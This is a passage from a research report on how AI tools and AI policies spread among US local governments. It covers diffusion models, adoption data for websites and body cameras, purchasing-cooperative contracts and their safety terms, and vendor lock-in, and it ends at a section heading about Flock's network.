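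DiMaggio and Powell expected technical uncertainty to affect how alike organizations become, and few local officials are certain about AI. A township supervisor who doesn't know what a good AI policy contains has good reason to borrow one from a respected city. The two governments may then have the same policy but behave differently, since the theory does not attribute the likeness to efficiency, as Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* explains. For example, the borrowed policy might send every purchase to a privacy office that the township doesn't have.

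Normative pressure should be weaker in the smallest places. Alton Henley argues in a Route Fifty commentary that federal guidance on AI spreads through professional networks that small towns do not belong to. A county administrator with a public administration degree hears what other counties are doing at a conference that a borough secretary who is also the treasurer probably does not attend.

### How researchers estimate adoption

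Most quantitative studies of diffusion use some form of event history analysis. The researcher makes one row of data for each government in each year, up to and including the year it adopts the policy. The row holds a 1 if the government adopts that year and a 0 if it doesn't. The model then estimates the probability that a government that has not yet adopted the policy will do so that year. Shipan and Volden's main models used more than 32,000 rows, because each city could adopt three kinds of law.

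That probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so researchers add up the influences into a score and pass the score through a logistic function. A simple version for counties, with invented coefficients, looks like this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −3.5 + 1.25 × S + 2 × N + 2 × M

Here p is the probability that a county adopts this year, and z is the score. S, for size, is the base-10 logarithm of the county's population divided by 20,000, so S is 0 for a county of 20,000 people and 1 for a county of 200,000. N is the share of neighboring counties that have already adopted, from 0 to 1. M is 1 if the state requires adoption and 0 if it doesn't.

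A county of 800,000 is 40 times as large as one of 20,000, so its S is about 1.6 and size adds 2 to its score. This example assumes that a tenth of each county's neighbors have an AI policy in the first year, that the share grows by a tenth every year, and that the state requires nothing. In the first year, the small county's score is −3.5 + 0.2 = −3.3, which gives a probability of 3.6 percent. The large county's score is −1.3, which gives 21 percent.

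| Year | Neighbors that have adopted | County of 20,000: chance this year | County of 20,000: chance of having adopted | County of 800,000: chance this year | County of 800,000: chance of having adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.6% | 4% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.3% | 8% | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.2% | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| 4 | 40% | 6.3% | 18% | 33% | 72% |
| 5 | 50% | 7.6% | 24% | 38% | 83% |

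The chance that a county still has no policy after five years is the product of its chances of not adopting one in each year. For the small county, that is 0.964 × 0.957 × 0.948 × 0.937 × 0.924, or about 0.76, so about 24 of every 100 such counties would have a policy by then, compared with about 83 of every 100 large ones.

If no neighbor ever adopted, the five-year shares would be 14 percent for the small county and 64 percent for the large one. A state mandate has a much larger effect on the small county. It adds 2 to the score, the same amount that size adds for the large county, so the small county's five-year share rises from 24 to 83 percent. The mandate raises both counties' odds by the same factor, but the large county's share is already high, so it rises only from 83 to almost 100 percent.

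Real estimates would differ. The invented size effect multiplies the odds by about seven, but in Shipan and Volden's learning model, 750,000 more residents raised the odds by only about 40 percent, with income, education and other differences among cities held constant. The mandate coefficient is also a guess, because their study includes no state law ordering cities to act.

### Websites and body cameras

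Two earlier technologies, including government websites, show how well the size prediction holds up. For *Is Your Local Government Plugged In?*, Norris, Fletcher and Holden (2001) surveyed 3,749 cities and counties in the fall of 2000, and half replied. Eighty-three percent of respondents had a website, including all those with 500,000 or more residents. The few respondents with under 10,000 residents that had sites had put them up within the previous two years. Scott (2006), in *E the People*, reports that M. J. Moon's 2002 analysis of the municipal answers found websites in 85 percent of more than 1,400 municipalities. Shipan and Volden cite Moon's finding that larger cities and those with a professional manager were more likely to have one.

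The gap in website ownership then mostly closed. In ICMA's *Electronic Government 2011*, 97 percent of respondents had a site. Both surveys went almost entirely to cities with more than 10,000 people and to counties with an executive or manager, so they can't show when the average village got a website.

Governments were slower to change what they did with their websites than to set them up, so counting websites would overstate the change. In 2000, 41 of the responding governments collected taxes online. By 2011, 36 percent did, and 34 percent took permit applications online, but more than half of respondents still placed their online services toward the one-way end of a five-point scale. In *E-Participation among American Local Governments*, Norris and Reddick (2013) used surveys from 2006 and 2011 and found that few local governments had adopted tools for residents to take part in decisions.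 According to UMBC, Norris's university, they concluded in a companion article the same year that local e-government was mainly a way to deliver information and services, and they expected it to stay that way.

Respondents in 2000 named staffing as an obstacle most often, at 67 percent, followed by money at 54 percent. Even so, 59 percent of the responding governments already had a written policy on employees' internet use. In 2011, 67 percent used social media and 63 percent had a written policy on it. These were larger, better-run places on average, but the figures suggest that governments can write usage rules within a few years if the subject worries them enough.

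Police body cameras provide a cleaner test because the federal government sampled agencies of every size. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018) reports that 47 percent of general police and sheriff's agencies had acquired cameras. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 percent of 699 agencies surveyed in 2025 had them.

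| Full-time officers | Had cameras in 2016 | Had cameras in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 10 | 49% | 85% |
| About 10 to 25 | 48% | 90% |
| About 25 to 50 | 42% | 94% |
| About 50 to 100 | 42% | 95% |
| More than about 100 | 60% | 97% |

The two surveys' size classes differ by about one officer. The 2016 column covers only local police departments with at least one full-time officer, and some of its figures combine Hyland's narrower classes. The 2025 column also includes sheriffs. Only 28 percent of agencies answered the 2025 survey, and Henry and colleagues warn that those with cameras may have been more likely to reply. The true 2025 figures are therefore probably lower, especially for small departments.

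Size did predict adoption among the largest departments, and about 80 percent of those with 500 or more officers had cameras in 2016. But departments with fewer than ten officers were more likely to have cameras than those with 25 to 99. The simple logistic model would not predict this, since its curve only rises with size. One reason is that a small department can equip everyone with a small purchase. Among departments that had cameras, 64 percent of those with fewer than 25 officers had given them to everyone they intended to equip. Only about 13 percent of the largest departments had done so, and 42 percent of the largest were still running pilots.

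Department size was more closely related to having camera rules than to having cameras. Among departments with cameras, 97 percent of the largest had a camera policy or a draft of one, compared with 84 percent of the smallest. Small departments' policies also covered less. Sixty-nine percent of large departments' policies dealt with telling people that an officer was recording them, compared with 42 percent of small departments' policies. Combining these figures, about two-thirds of large departments with cameras had a written rule on telling people they were being recorded, compared with about a third of small ones. This is the most useful finding in the body-camera record for anyone who wants a safety requirement to reach small governments.

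Cost explains much of the delay. In both surveys, it was the reason agencies without cameras gave most often for not having them. The federal Bureau of Justice Assistance now runs a grant program for small, rural and tribal agencies. The grants may have helped small departments catch up, though neither survey measured their effect.

### What seems to predict AI adoption

An event history analysis of AI adoption in local government would need dated adoptions for hundreds of governments over several years. The research from 2025 and 2026 is mostly surveys and document reviews, which provide hints about each mechanism but no estimates of how strongly it affects adoption.

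Lack of capacity is the barrier that comes up most often. In survey results that ICMA published, 63 percent of municipal respondents called limited expertise or staffing the biggest barrier to adopting or expanding AI, ahead of funding at 41 percent. Local governments gave similar answers about websites about 25 years earlier. However, *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026) reports that the survey covered only 54 municipal officials. Tyler Technologies, which conducted it, sells software to local governments and could benefit from the finding that they lack capacity.

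There is some evidence that officials borrow from one another. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* describes a review of AI policy documents from 21 cities and counties, which found that governments drew on texts from elsewhere. Large cities seem to go first. According to Route Fifty's *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers* (2025), Boston's technology chief, Santiago Garces, wrote guidelines for staff soon after ChatGPT's release because he expected employees to use it anyway, and many other cities and counties have since written similar ones. Neither account shows whether the later governments checked how the earlier policies had worked, so we can't tell learning from imitation.

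In Japan, larger governments formally adopted generative AI first, according to the ministry's counts. In the United States, police agencies have been slow to use AI on their camera footage. Of the agencies with cameras that Henry and colleagues surveyed, only 3 percent had adopted software to review the footage, and about 14 percent had explored doing so.

Individual use follows a different pattern and varies with age. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 84 percent of public workers under 30 used AI, compared with 66 percent of those over 60. The figures combine several countries, so they may not fit American towns exactly. Still, if age matters that much, a township with a young clerk may use more AI than a city department ten times its size.

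Some county data on AI use can't test the theory. The *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (2026) estimates AI use by residents, not governments, in every US county from records of Microsoft users' activity. For tiny counties such as Harding County, New Mexico, with 635 people, the estimate comes almost entirely from neighboring counties and from the local age mix and degree of urbanization. Using those estimates as evidence that neighbors influence each other would be circular, because the model already assumes that neighboring counties are similar.

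### When nobody decides to adopt

The main objection to applying this research to AI is that models of how policies and technologies spread count formal decisions to adopt, and much AI enters local governments without one. For example, a free chatbot account has no adoption date.

This leaves out some users and also biases the estimates. Route Fifty's *How counties are priming themselves for AI innovation* (2025) describes an index that ranks counties on AI adoption using requests for proposals, board minutes and published plans, with Miami-Dade County in first place. Large counties produce far more of these documents. A small county whose staff use chatbots every day could score near zero, and a model fitted to such data would exaggerate the effect of size on adoption.

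Shared vendors can make it look as if governments influenced one another when they did not. If one company supplies permit software to 30 neighboring townships and switches on an AI feature for all of them in the same month, a researcher could easily mistake the simultaneous adoption for imitation or learning. Shipan and Volden faced a milder version of this problem, since similar cities may pass similar laws for their own reasons, and they controlled for city characteristics. To control for shared vendors, a researcher would need to know which vendors each government uses.

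The standard method also drops a government from the data once it adopts. This works for smoking laws, which cities rarely repealed, but works badly for AI tools that a vendor can change every month and a city can abandon. As Gilardi points out, researchers can also study how abandonment spreads, but most have focused on adoption.

The objection nearly defeats predictions about which small governments *use* AI. Rogers's S-curve may still describe the overall rise in use, but the models give no reason to expect small places to be the last to have it. The objection is much weaker for AI *rules*, because someone has to write and approve a rule, and that leaves a date. It is therefore still reasonable to expect large cities to write rules first and small governments to follow, often by copying rules that may fit them badly. Body cameras suggest how use and rules might combine, since small agencies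 use them about as often as mid-sized ones but have fewer and less detailed rules. The Pennsylvania survey also fits this pattern, as it found generative AI in common use with few policies to govern it.

The finding about the timing of imitation still applies to small governments, but less strongly. If the smoking laws are a guide, a big city's example influences its smaller neighbors most in the first year or two, so a model policy would be most likely to spread if it were ready when the nearest large city acts. Nobody has tested this for AI or for places with fewer than 50,000 people. Competition probably matters less for AI than for smoking, since a town that restricts its own use of AI doesn't risk losing restaurant customers to its neighbors. Officials may still worry, though, that a vendor will turn down a small customer with unusual demands.

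The finding about state law looks the most reliable, because a state can act without waiting for a town to learn about a policy, decide it is good and find time to copy it. Shipan and Volden found signs that very small cities gave way to state action somewhat more readily than larger ones. Their data record only whether cities passed laws, not whether people there smoked less.

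## What do purchasing cooperatives do to the terms on which AI is bought?

A purchasing cooperative negotiates with suppliers on behalf of hundreds or thousands of governments, most of which take no part in the bargaining. Its contracts mostly set ordinary commercial terms on price, liability and insurance, though they could also give a township with no lawyer AI safety terms that it could not win alone. Buyers can negotiate further terms on accuracy, bias or human review, but the smallest are the least able to.

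### How one chatbot reached a city

In spring 2024, the city of Kirkland, Washington, ordered a chatbot from Citibot, a company that sells them to local governments. The order covered web chat, text messages and translation, for a total of $21,500 to $28,300 a year. Citibot's *Contract/Purchase Order* (2024) places the sale under a master agreement of NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative purchasing arm of the National Association of State Procurement Officials, and adopts all of that agreement's terms. Some of Citibot's obligations to Kirkland are therefore set out in a separate contract that others negotiated.

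A cooperative purchase starts when a lead government runs a full solicitation and announces that other governments may use the result. At NASPO ValuePoint, the lead is a state. Utah, for example, ran the competition for cloud and software contracts that NASPO ValuePoint awarded to 58 suppliers. Each winner signs a master agreement, which sets the terms of sale for everyone who buys under it.

A state or city can join a master agreement by signing a participating addendum, a further contract with the supplier that may change the agreement's terms. The State of Iowa's *Participating Addendum* to a Sourcewell agreement with the technology reseller SHI overrides the master agreement wherever the two conflict, and it excludes temporary IT staff from the deal. Some cooperatives require less paperwork. One local body's agreement to join Sourcewell requires no payment or purchases, and either side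 can end it on 30 days' notice.

The buyer then places its order. NASPO ValuePoint does not issue purchase orders or manage individual sales, and it tells buyers to follow their own rules and approval thresholds. A cooperative contract thus replaces the buyer's own competitive bidding but need not replace its internal review. A city can still review AI purchases made this way, but many of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied let such purchases skip the procurement department.

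The supplier pays the cooperative a fee. In one Sourcewell agreement the fee is a percentage of each sale, and the supplier must include it in its prices instead of billing the buyer separately. The cooperative therefore earns more when governments buy more, and a safety term that drove away suppliers would cost it money. No public evidence shows a cooperative rejecting a safety term for this reason, but lost sales would probably come up if someone asked for one.

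### Three cooperatives that sell AI

Sourcewell is a service cooperative in Staples, Minnesota, and legally a unit of local government. TXShare belongs to the North Central Texas Council of Governments, a regional body based in Arlington. Both have run competitions specifically for AI. Buyers can also get AI through NASPO ValuePoint's broader technology agreements.

| | NASPO ValuePoint | Sourcewell | TXShare |
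|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the competition | A lead state, such as Utah | Sourcewell itself | The regional council |
| Contracts that carry AI | Cloud, software and other technology agreements | AI services, awarded April 2025; AI platforms and services, solicited in 2026 | AI solutions and AI consultancy, announced in 2025 |
| Suppliers | 58 in one cloud and software competition | Four listed so far under the 2026 solicitation | 77, of which 42 for solutions and 35 for consultancy |
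| Who can buy | States and, subject to state rules, local governments | Public agencies in the United States and Canada | Local governments and nonprofits nationwide |

TXShare received 108 bids and awarded contracts to 77 suppliers, or 71 percent. According to Dallas Innovates' *NCTCOG's TXShare and Civic Marketplace Launch Competitively Bid AI Contracts*, the regional council's director, Todd Little, called the result a "rigorously curated marketplace" and criticized other cooperatives for rewarding participation over discernment. A cooperative that wants to offer choice has reason to accept every competent bidder, so the high success rate doesn't prove that the vetting was weak. But the list includes 42 suppliers of AI solutions, so a town still has to do most of the choosing itself.

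Civic Marketplace, the company that hosts the TXShare contracts, says they spare local staff from writing AI solicitations, vetting suppliers and evaluating complex AI products. This offer is very attractive to low-capacity governments, but the claim is only partly true. The contracts cover more than 70 uses of AI. An evaluation panel can check a company's finances, references and security practices once for all buyers, but it can't check how a permit-review tool handles one town's building code. Andrews (2025), in *New AI contracts available to US local governments*, repeats the cooperative's description of the suppliers as vetted, but neither Andrews nor Civic Marketplace explains what the panel tested.

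Sourcewell is also trying to make it easier to choose AI products. *New pilot helps cities procure AI cooperatively* (Andrews, 2026) describes an online marketplace that Sourcewell opened with a company called Glass. Buyers can compare AI products by features, integrations, deployment options and uses, and an AI tool ranks suppliers after the buyer enters its type of organization, priorities, budget and timeline. Andrews does not list error rates or audit results among the criteria. If Glass added them and suppliers had the figures, a clerk could compare products on safety without knowing which questions to ask.

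### What a Sourcewell AI agreement contains

Sourcewell's first AI competition closed in November 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Readiness, Implementation, and Support Services* dates the award to April 23, 2025. One winner, the St. Louis company World Wide Technology, can sell governments everything from an AI readiness assessment to a custom-built AI model under Sourcewell's *Master Agreement #110724*. The agreement expires in March 2029, and the two sides can extend it to a total of seven years.

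The agreement's three articles cover general terms, the supplier's obligations to Sourcewell, and its obligations to the governments that buy. None contains a clause specific to AI. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, advises AI buyers to ask for performance data from real settings, check for bias where AI affects eligibility, insist on human oversight, and find out who owns the data and whether they can take it with them when they leave. The articles require none of these things. They do include a page or more of duties tied to federal grants, on matters such as construction wages, recycled materials and clean water.

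Some of the general terms could still help after an AI failure. World Wide Technology warrants that what it sells has no design defects, will suit its ordinary use and complies with the law. A city whose chatbot invented parking rules could argue that it was defective. The argument would be easier to win if the contract stated how often the chatbot may be wrong, because nobody has settled what counts as a defect in software that is expected to make some mistakes.

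Sourcewell's master agreement requires the supplier to cover the cost if someone sues Sourcewell over a faulty design, but it leaves each buying government to negotiate the same protection for itself. A city with a procurement specialist who negotiates such terms, like one whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed, may get that protection, while a borough that signs the supplier's order form under the same agreement may not.

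Buyers may use their own forms and negotiate extra terms, which can replace those in the master agreement where the buyer considers it necessary. One can reasonably argue for keeping AI terms out of the master agreement, because it covers services as different as staff training and custom software, and nobody can demand test results for a model that doesn't exist yet. The supplier's proposal is also part of the contract, so any safety promise in it is binding, but a buyer has to know to look for it.

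Two administrative clauses could matter more for safety than the warranties. One lets the supplier ask to add or change products at any time. The request must describe and justify the change and include a full new price list, and it amends the agreement once both sides sign. The request form does not have to include test results or known weaknesses, but Sourcewell could require them without a new competition, because it must approve each request.

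The other clause requires the supplier to report every sale each quarter, with the buyer's name and address, what it bought and the price. Sourcewell therefore holds a dated list of purchases by named governments, which no survey of local AI use has produced. The agreement is subject to Minnesota's public records law, so researchers could try asking for the reports. The list would cover only sales under Sourcewell's contracts, but those include sales to the sort of small buyers who rarely answer surveys.

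### Safety as something to buy

Sourcewell's second AI solicitation, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence*, which closed in June 2026, is much more detailed about safety. The notice divides the competition into three lots, for AI platforms, for professional services, and for suppliers that provide both and accept responsibility for the outcome. The services lot covers designing audit mechanisms, bias controls and human review, as well as monitoring a model's accuracy after launch, correcting the model as conditions change, and watching for attempts to tamper with its data.

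The notice lists these sensible safeguards as services that governments may buy, not as conditions that every AI product in the contract must meet. A county with money and a concerned IT director can hire a firm to monitor its benefits software for errors, but a county that lacks both can buy the software alone. The full request for proposals may also ask bidders about their own safeguards, but their answers protect later buyers only if they affect the award or become part of the contract.

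The third lot comes closer to a requirement, because its suppliers must take responsibility for the performance of the whole system, including parts from other companies. Local governments often buy from a reseller or integrator that didn't build the underlying model, and without such a term each company can blame the other when something goes wrong. The term doesn't set a standard of performance, but it gives the buyer one company to hold responsible.

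The notice also leaves out AI features that vendors add to existing software, perhaps the kind of AI that low-capacity governments are most likely to receive. To qualify for the platform lot, a product must be a standalone AI system, and the notice excludes AI agents that work only inside one company's software. An AI feature added to a town's accounting program would therefore come in under the accounting contract. Safety terms in Sourcewell's AI agreements would not cover it unless they were also written into the ordinary software agreements.

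Sourcewell lists four awards so far. It may reopen each lot to new suppliers every six months, and it will judge them on the same evaluation factors as the first group. This keeps the competition fair, but suppliers that apply years later will still be scored under the 2026 rules. The notice gives the contract length both as a ten-year maximum and as four years with three possible one-year extensions. Either way, the contracts could outlast several generations of AI models.

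A cooperative contract can stay in use for years after its terms were written. Strategic Communications' *Contract for Cloud Services and Solutions*, a page on the company's NASPO ValuePoint agreement, lists a term from September 2016 to September 2026. A government that used the contract in its last years bought on terms whose basic structure was set six years before ChatGPT's release. Amendments can update such terms, but both sides have to agree to them.

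### What the state contracts contain

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure what American public AI contracts contain. It classifies 3,771 provisions from 215 contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It includes Utah because that state started many of the NASPO ValuePoint agreements that other governments use, so the results are relevant to cooperative buying.

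| Kind of provision | Share | Approximate number | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as clauses on natural disasters and indemnification | 77% | 2,900 | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and breach notices | 3.0% | 113 | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as non-discrimination and bias testing | 2.4% | 91 | 0.4 |

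The last two columns are calculated from the published shares and totals. If the 3,771 provisions are everything in the 215 contracts, at most 42 percent of the contracts can have a fairness provision, because there are only about 91 such provisions. More than half therefore have none. By the same reasoning, nearly half or more have no cybersecurity provision.

That last result is surprising for technology contracts, and is a reason to be cautious about the counts. The contracts average fewer than 18 provisions, while the Sourcewell agreement alone has 48 numbered clauses. Some of the 215 may be short documents that adopt another contract's terms, as Kirkland's order does, and the missing protections could be in that other contract. Kim and Kesari describe the research as ongoing. They do not explain in their memo how they chose the 215 from the more than 1,000 AI contracts they identified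 in the three states, or how they sorted the provisions.

The percentages are also only a rough measure of safety. A contract with one strict testing clause among 50 routine ones scores 2 percent and may protect people well. The categories can mislead in both directions. A clause that makes the vendor pay for a lawsuit over biased results would count as boilerplate, because Kim and Kesari put indemnification there. The right to audit counts as transparency, but in the Sourcewell agreement it covers prices, fees and sales records, not how an AI system reaches its results. A non-discrimination clause may cover only how the vendor treats its own workers. The true share of provisions that govern the AI's behavior could therefore be lower than the table suggests.

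To study the role of cooperatives, Kim and Kesari used the data behind *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. EPIC had gathered 621 AI contracts from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. More than four out of five had gone through the purchasing cooperative NASPO ValuePoint. The median contract was worth about $1 million, and the average length was seven years.

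These are state contracts, and nobody has comparable data for counties, cities or school districts. The four-in-five figure probably overstates the local share, because a $20 subscription or a free chatbot account leaves no contract to collect. It may also overstate the state share, since researchers can find cooperatives' published agreements more easily than contracts in an agency's files. The data also predate most government use of generative AI. Still, if NASPO ValuePoint handled anywhere near that share, a few lead states have had a great deal of influence over the terms on which other states buy AI.

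The contract counts don't show whether better clauses prevent harm. Kim and Kesari cite Michigan, where the unemployment agency's MiDAS software wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. They report that 93 percent of its fraud findings were false. Neither the original contract nor the one for its replacement, a ten-year agreement with Deloitte, had meaningful terms on bias testing, algorithmic transparency or independent audits. They argue that such terms could have exposed the errors early. This is plausible, because with an error rate that high, an auditor who checked 20 cases would almost certainly have noticed. But Michigan's own staff could have done the same check without a clause, so a clause would have helped mainly by making the check somebody's job.

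### Buying from federal contracts

Local governments can also use some contracts negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. GSA's schedule contracts are long-term agreements that give federal agencies preset terms and maximum prices from many suppliers. The E-Government Act of 2002 also let state and local governments buy information technology through these contracts, under a program called Cooperative Purchasing.

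A local order under this program creates a new contract between the supplier and the local government. The contract includes most of the schedule contract's terms, but the federal government is not a party to it, does not guarantee payment and does not handle disputes. Suppliers choose whether to take part and may turn down individual local orders. The local government can add terms that its own laws require if they don't conflict with the schedule contract.

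GSA published a draft AI contract clause, 552.239-7001, in March 2026 and revised it in June. The March version restricted suppliers from training models on government data, which would help a town whose staff handle medical or police records. It also gave the government the right to use the AI for any lawful purpose and barred systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Some of those policies are safety restrictions, such as limits on surveillance, so a clause like this would remove a check on how an agency uses the tool while protecting residents' data.

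The clause would affect a town only if the supplier's schedule contract included it and its duties extended to non-federal buyers. Under the general rules on local orders, the first condition is easy to check, but the second is open to argument, because a duty owed to the federal government does not obviously extend to a township. A local lawyer who wants the data protections would do better to write them into the order in the town's own name. A town that wants to keep a supplier's limits on surveillance should check whether the contract includes the clause before ordering.

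### One weak contract, or one good clause

Kim and Kesari worry that boilerplate in the first contract becomes the template for every government that joins. The same mechanism could spread good terms, and it probably has for data protection. A cooperative master agreement that the State of Iowa has posted bars the supplier from collecting, accessing or using data about a buyer's individual users except as strictly necessary to provide the service, and from selling information about how the buyer uses it. The clause concerns cloud services and doesn't mention AI, but on a plain reading it would stop a supplier from training a general-purpose model on a town's records, without the town having to ask for that protection.

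Lead governments can also resist supplier demands that a small buyer could not. When the State of Arizona negotiated a cooperative agreement in 2021, a bidder relayed Oracle's request to add its supplemental terms to the master agreement. Oracle argued that leaving them out would burden the governments that joined later. Arizona refused, and Oracle withdrew the request, according to the State of Arizona's *Master Agreement*.

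Oracle's terms were to come back in the negotiations over each participating addendum, which weakens the example. Arizona kept them out of the shared contract, but every state or city that joined had to face them separately, often with less bargaining power than Arizona had. Oracle had a point about the burden. A lead government that leaves a hard question out of the master agreement may protect its own standards while passing the question to buyers less able to deal with it. The same thing happens when a cooperative leaves AI safety to the buyer's order form.

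Competition among cooperatives limits what any one of them can require of suppliers. Citibot, which sold to Kirkland under a NASPO ValuePoint agreement, was also among the suppliers that welcomed TXShare's AI contracts. If one cooperative demanded accuracy tests and another didn't, a supplier with poor results could steer its customers to the second, and a town in a hurry would have little reason to object. A strict clause would be harder to avoid if the large cooperatives adopted it together, or if states let their local governments use only cooperative contracts that contained it.

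Weak terms are also slow to replace. They apply from the first order, and improving them takes a new competition or an amendment that the supplier will sign. Even then, orders already placed may keep their old terms, and under Sourcewell's agreement they can outlast the master agreement. A cooperative does have some bargaining power in the meantime. Sourcewell can end its agreement with World Wide Technology on 60 days' notice without giving a reason, so it could credibly threaten to do so if the supplier refused a safety amendment, though ending the agreement would mean giving up its fees on future sales.

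The kind of clause matters most for low-capacity governments. A right to inspect a vendor's test results is of little use to a borough where nobody can interpret them. A cooperative could instead require the results before it awards the contract, have its own experts read them, and remove products that fail. The borough would then choose from products that experts had already checked, with no extra work for its clerk. Sourcewell already reviews suppliers at least once a year on matters including pricing, fees and performance problems, so it could ask for updated results during those reviews.

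## How far does dependence on vendors limit what a local government can demand?

A local government can demand better terms from a vendor only to the extent that it can credibly threaten to leave. Vendor lock-in weakens that threat because changing suppliers is so expensive that the buyer accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. Lock-in is strongest for the systems a county uses every day, such as payroll and court records, and much weaker for tools that staff could do without. Governments can regain some power by buying together. Denmark's municipalities did this through a jointly owned company, but it took them years.

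### How lock-in builds up

A government comes to depend on a vendor gradually, through ordinary use. When a county moves its payroll, permits or property records into a vendor's system, it stores them in the vendor's format. To leave, it must export the records, translate them into a new format and check that nothing is missing. Sometimes the vendor also controls what the county can export. Three employees of cities with more than 500,000 residents told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had refused to give them data about city workers or residents.

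Switching vendors becomes harder once staff have learned a system. A payroll clerk with eight years' practice knows which screen to use when an employee holds two jobs, and most of that knowledge is useless in a rival's product. The IT office also connects the software to other systems, so that payroll sends totals to accounting and accounting sends payments to the bank. A government that replaces its payroll system has to rebuild those links. Contracts that run for years add to the cost of switching, because a government that leaves early may have to pay for the old and new systems at once.

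When a vendor adds an AI feature in the eighth year of a contract, the local government has far more to lose by leaving than it had when it signed. This can limit what the government can demand, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

### When leaving pays

In an invented example, a county with about 60 office staff pays $200,000 a year for the software that runs its payroll, benefits and property records. A town with four office staff pays $20,000 a year for a smaller version.

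| Cost of changing supplier | County | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Converting and checking records | $120,000 | $25,000 |
| Training staff (25 hours each at $40 an hour) | $60,000 | $4,000 |
| Rebuilding links to other systems ($24,000 each) | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| Running both systems for three months | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $350,000 | $58,000 |
| Total spread over five years, per year | $70,000 | $11,600 |
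| Yearly cost as a share of the current fee | 35% | 58% |

A government gains by switching when

T × (P − R + H) > S

T is the number of years the government expects to keep the new system, P is the current vendor's yearly fee, R is the rival's fee, H is what the current vendor's poor safety terms cost the government each year, and S is the one-time cost of leaving the current vendor.

If a rival offers the county an equally good and equally safe system for $200,000, the current vendor can raise its fee to almost $270,000 before the county gains by leaving. The town, a smaller customer, is more tied to its vendor in this example. Its vendor can raise the fee by 58 percent, because the cost of converting records and rebuilding a link does not fall in proportion to the fee.

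Safety terms work the same way. Suppose the county's vendor adds an AI feature that screens benefit claims for fraud and won't let the county turn it off. The feature wrongly flags 40 honest applicants a year, while the rival's version would flag 10. Each wrong flag costs the county $1,500 in staff time and appeals, so the extra 30 cost it $45,000 a year. That is less than $70,000, so the county stays, and the vendor could still raise its fee by almost $25,000 without losing the county's business.

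Each wrong flag might also cost the family $2,000 in late rent and lost wages. With those losses included, the feature does $105,000 of harm a year, and the community as a whole would be better off if the county switched. But the families' losses don't appear in the county's budget, so a board that looks only at the county's costs will stay with the vendor.

A long contract makes switching even harder to justify. If the county owes two more years of fees, leaving now adds $400,000 to the cost but removes the $50,000 for running both systems, which those fees already cover. The total comes to $700,000, or $140,000 a year, which is more than switching is worth even when the families' losses count. The county would do better to make its demands shortly before the contract expires, or before it first signs, when it has nothing to convert. In practice, boards also worry that a migration will fail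 and leave employees unpaid, which makes them more cautious than the formula alone would justify.

### How concentrated the markets are

Lock-in matters more when buyers have few rivals to switch to. The best-documented American market is the one for license plate readers. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs the country's largest such system, according to WAND, an Illinois television station that covered a state audit of the company. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, which would be more than a quarter of the roughly 18,000 in the United States. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley put its network at more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. These figures probably originate with the company, and nobody has compared them with its competitors' totals, so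 they don't show its market share.

The best independent evidence on vendor dependence in police evidence systems comes from a lawsuit. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, challenged Axon's purchase of Vievu, a smaller rival that made police body cameras. Axon also sells the online system where departments store their footage. The commission argued that the deal had reduced competition in an already concentrated market, but it dropped the case in 2023 without a ruling on that claim.

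The public record on county and town administrative software is mostly about mergers. Between 2017 and 2019, CivicPlus, a Kansas company that builds websites for local governments, bought makers of software for recreation programs, meeting agendas and residents' service requests. In 2021, it bought Municode, which hosts local legal codes. A town that had chosen separate suppliers for these jobs could end up with a single supplier without choosing to.

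In Denmark, the IT company KMD controlled access to most of the data that local governments used, so its competitors depended on KMD, according to the Danish Competition Authority's *The DCA ends investigation of KMD and SAP* (2007). This is the data-format problem on a national scale, because a rival could offer a better system and still be unable to load a municipality's records into it.

### What vendors refused

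Employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues said that many vendors would not give cities basic information. Some vendors cited intellectual property as a reason not to answer the AI questions in an RFP or to complete an AI FactSheet. Two employees could not find out whether a vendor would train its models on their city's data. Three asked for accuracy figures broken down by groups such as race or sex and did not get them.

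Vendors also refused requests from employees after their cities had signed contracts. Two employees said vendors would not let their city opt out of new AI features, and three said vendors would not let their city opt out of having its data used for AI training. One city's gunshot detection vendor did not share performance evaluations or explain how to conduct one, so an IT analyst and her colleagues devised their own measures.

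All three employees who failed to get the accuracy figures by group worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, so being large did not guarantee that a city could get them. Small cities may report fewer refusals because they ask fewer questions. Many of their staff felt behind on AI, and those without AI standards were often unsure what to ask.

One medium-sized city, with between 200,000 and 500,000 residents, turned down a vendor that called its performance data proprietary. The city's policy required AI review and did not accept "proprietary" as an answer, and its reviewer had the authority to decide. Her bargaining power came from a local rule that let her refuse, which a county of 20,000 could also adopt. It also helped that this was a new purchase, so the city had nothing to migrate. She would have found it much harder to refuse an AI feature in the payroll system the city already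 used.

The researchers did not interview vendors, and some refusals may be innocent. A small company may never have measured its accuracy by race, and a reseller may not know what data trained the model it sells. The city cannot judge the product's safety in either case, but it needs a different remedy for a vendor that has no test results than for one that is hiding them.

### How Flock's network spread

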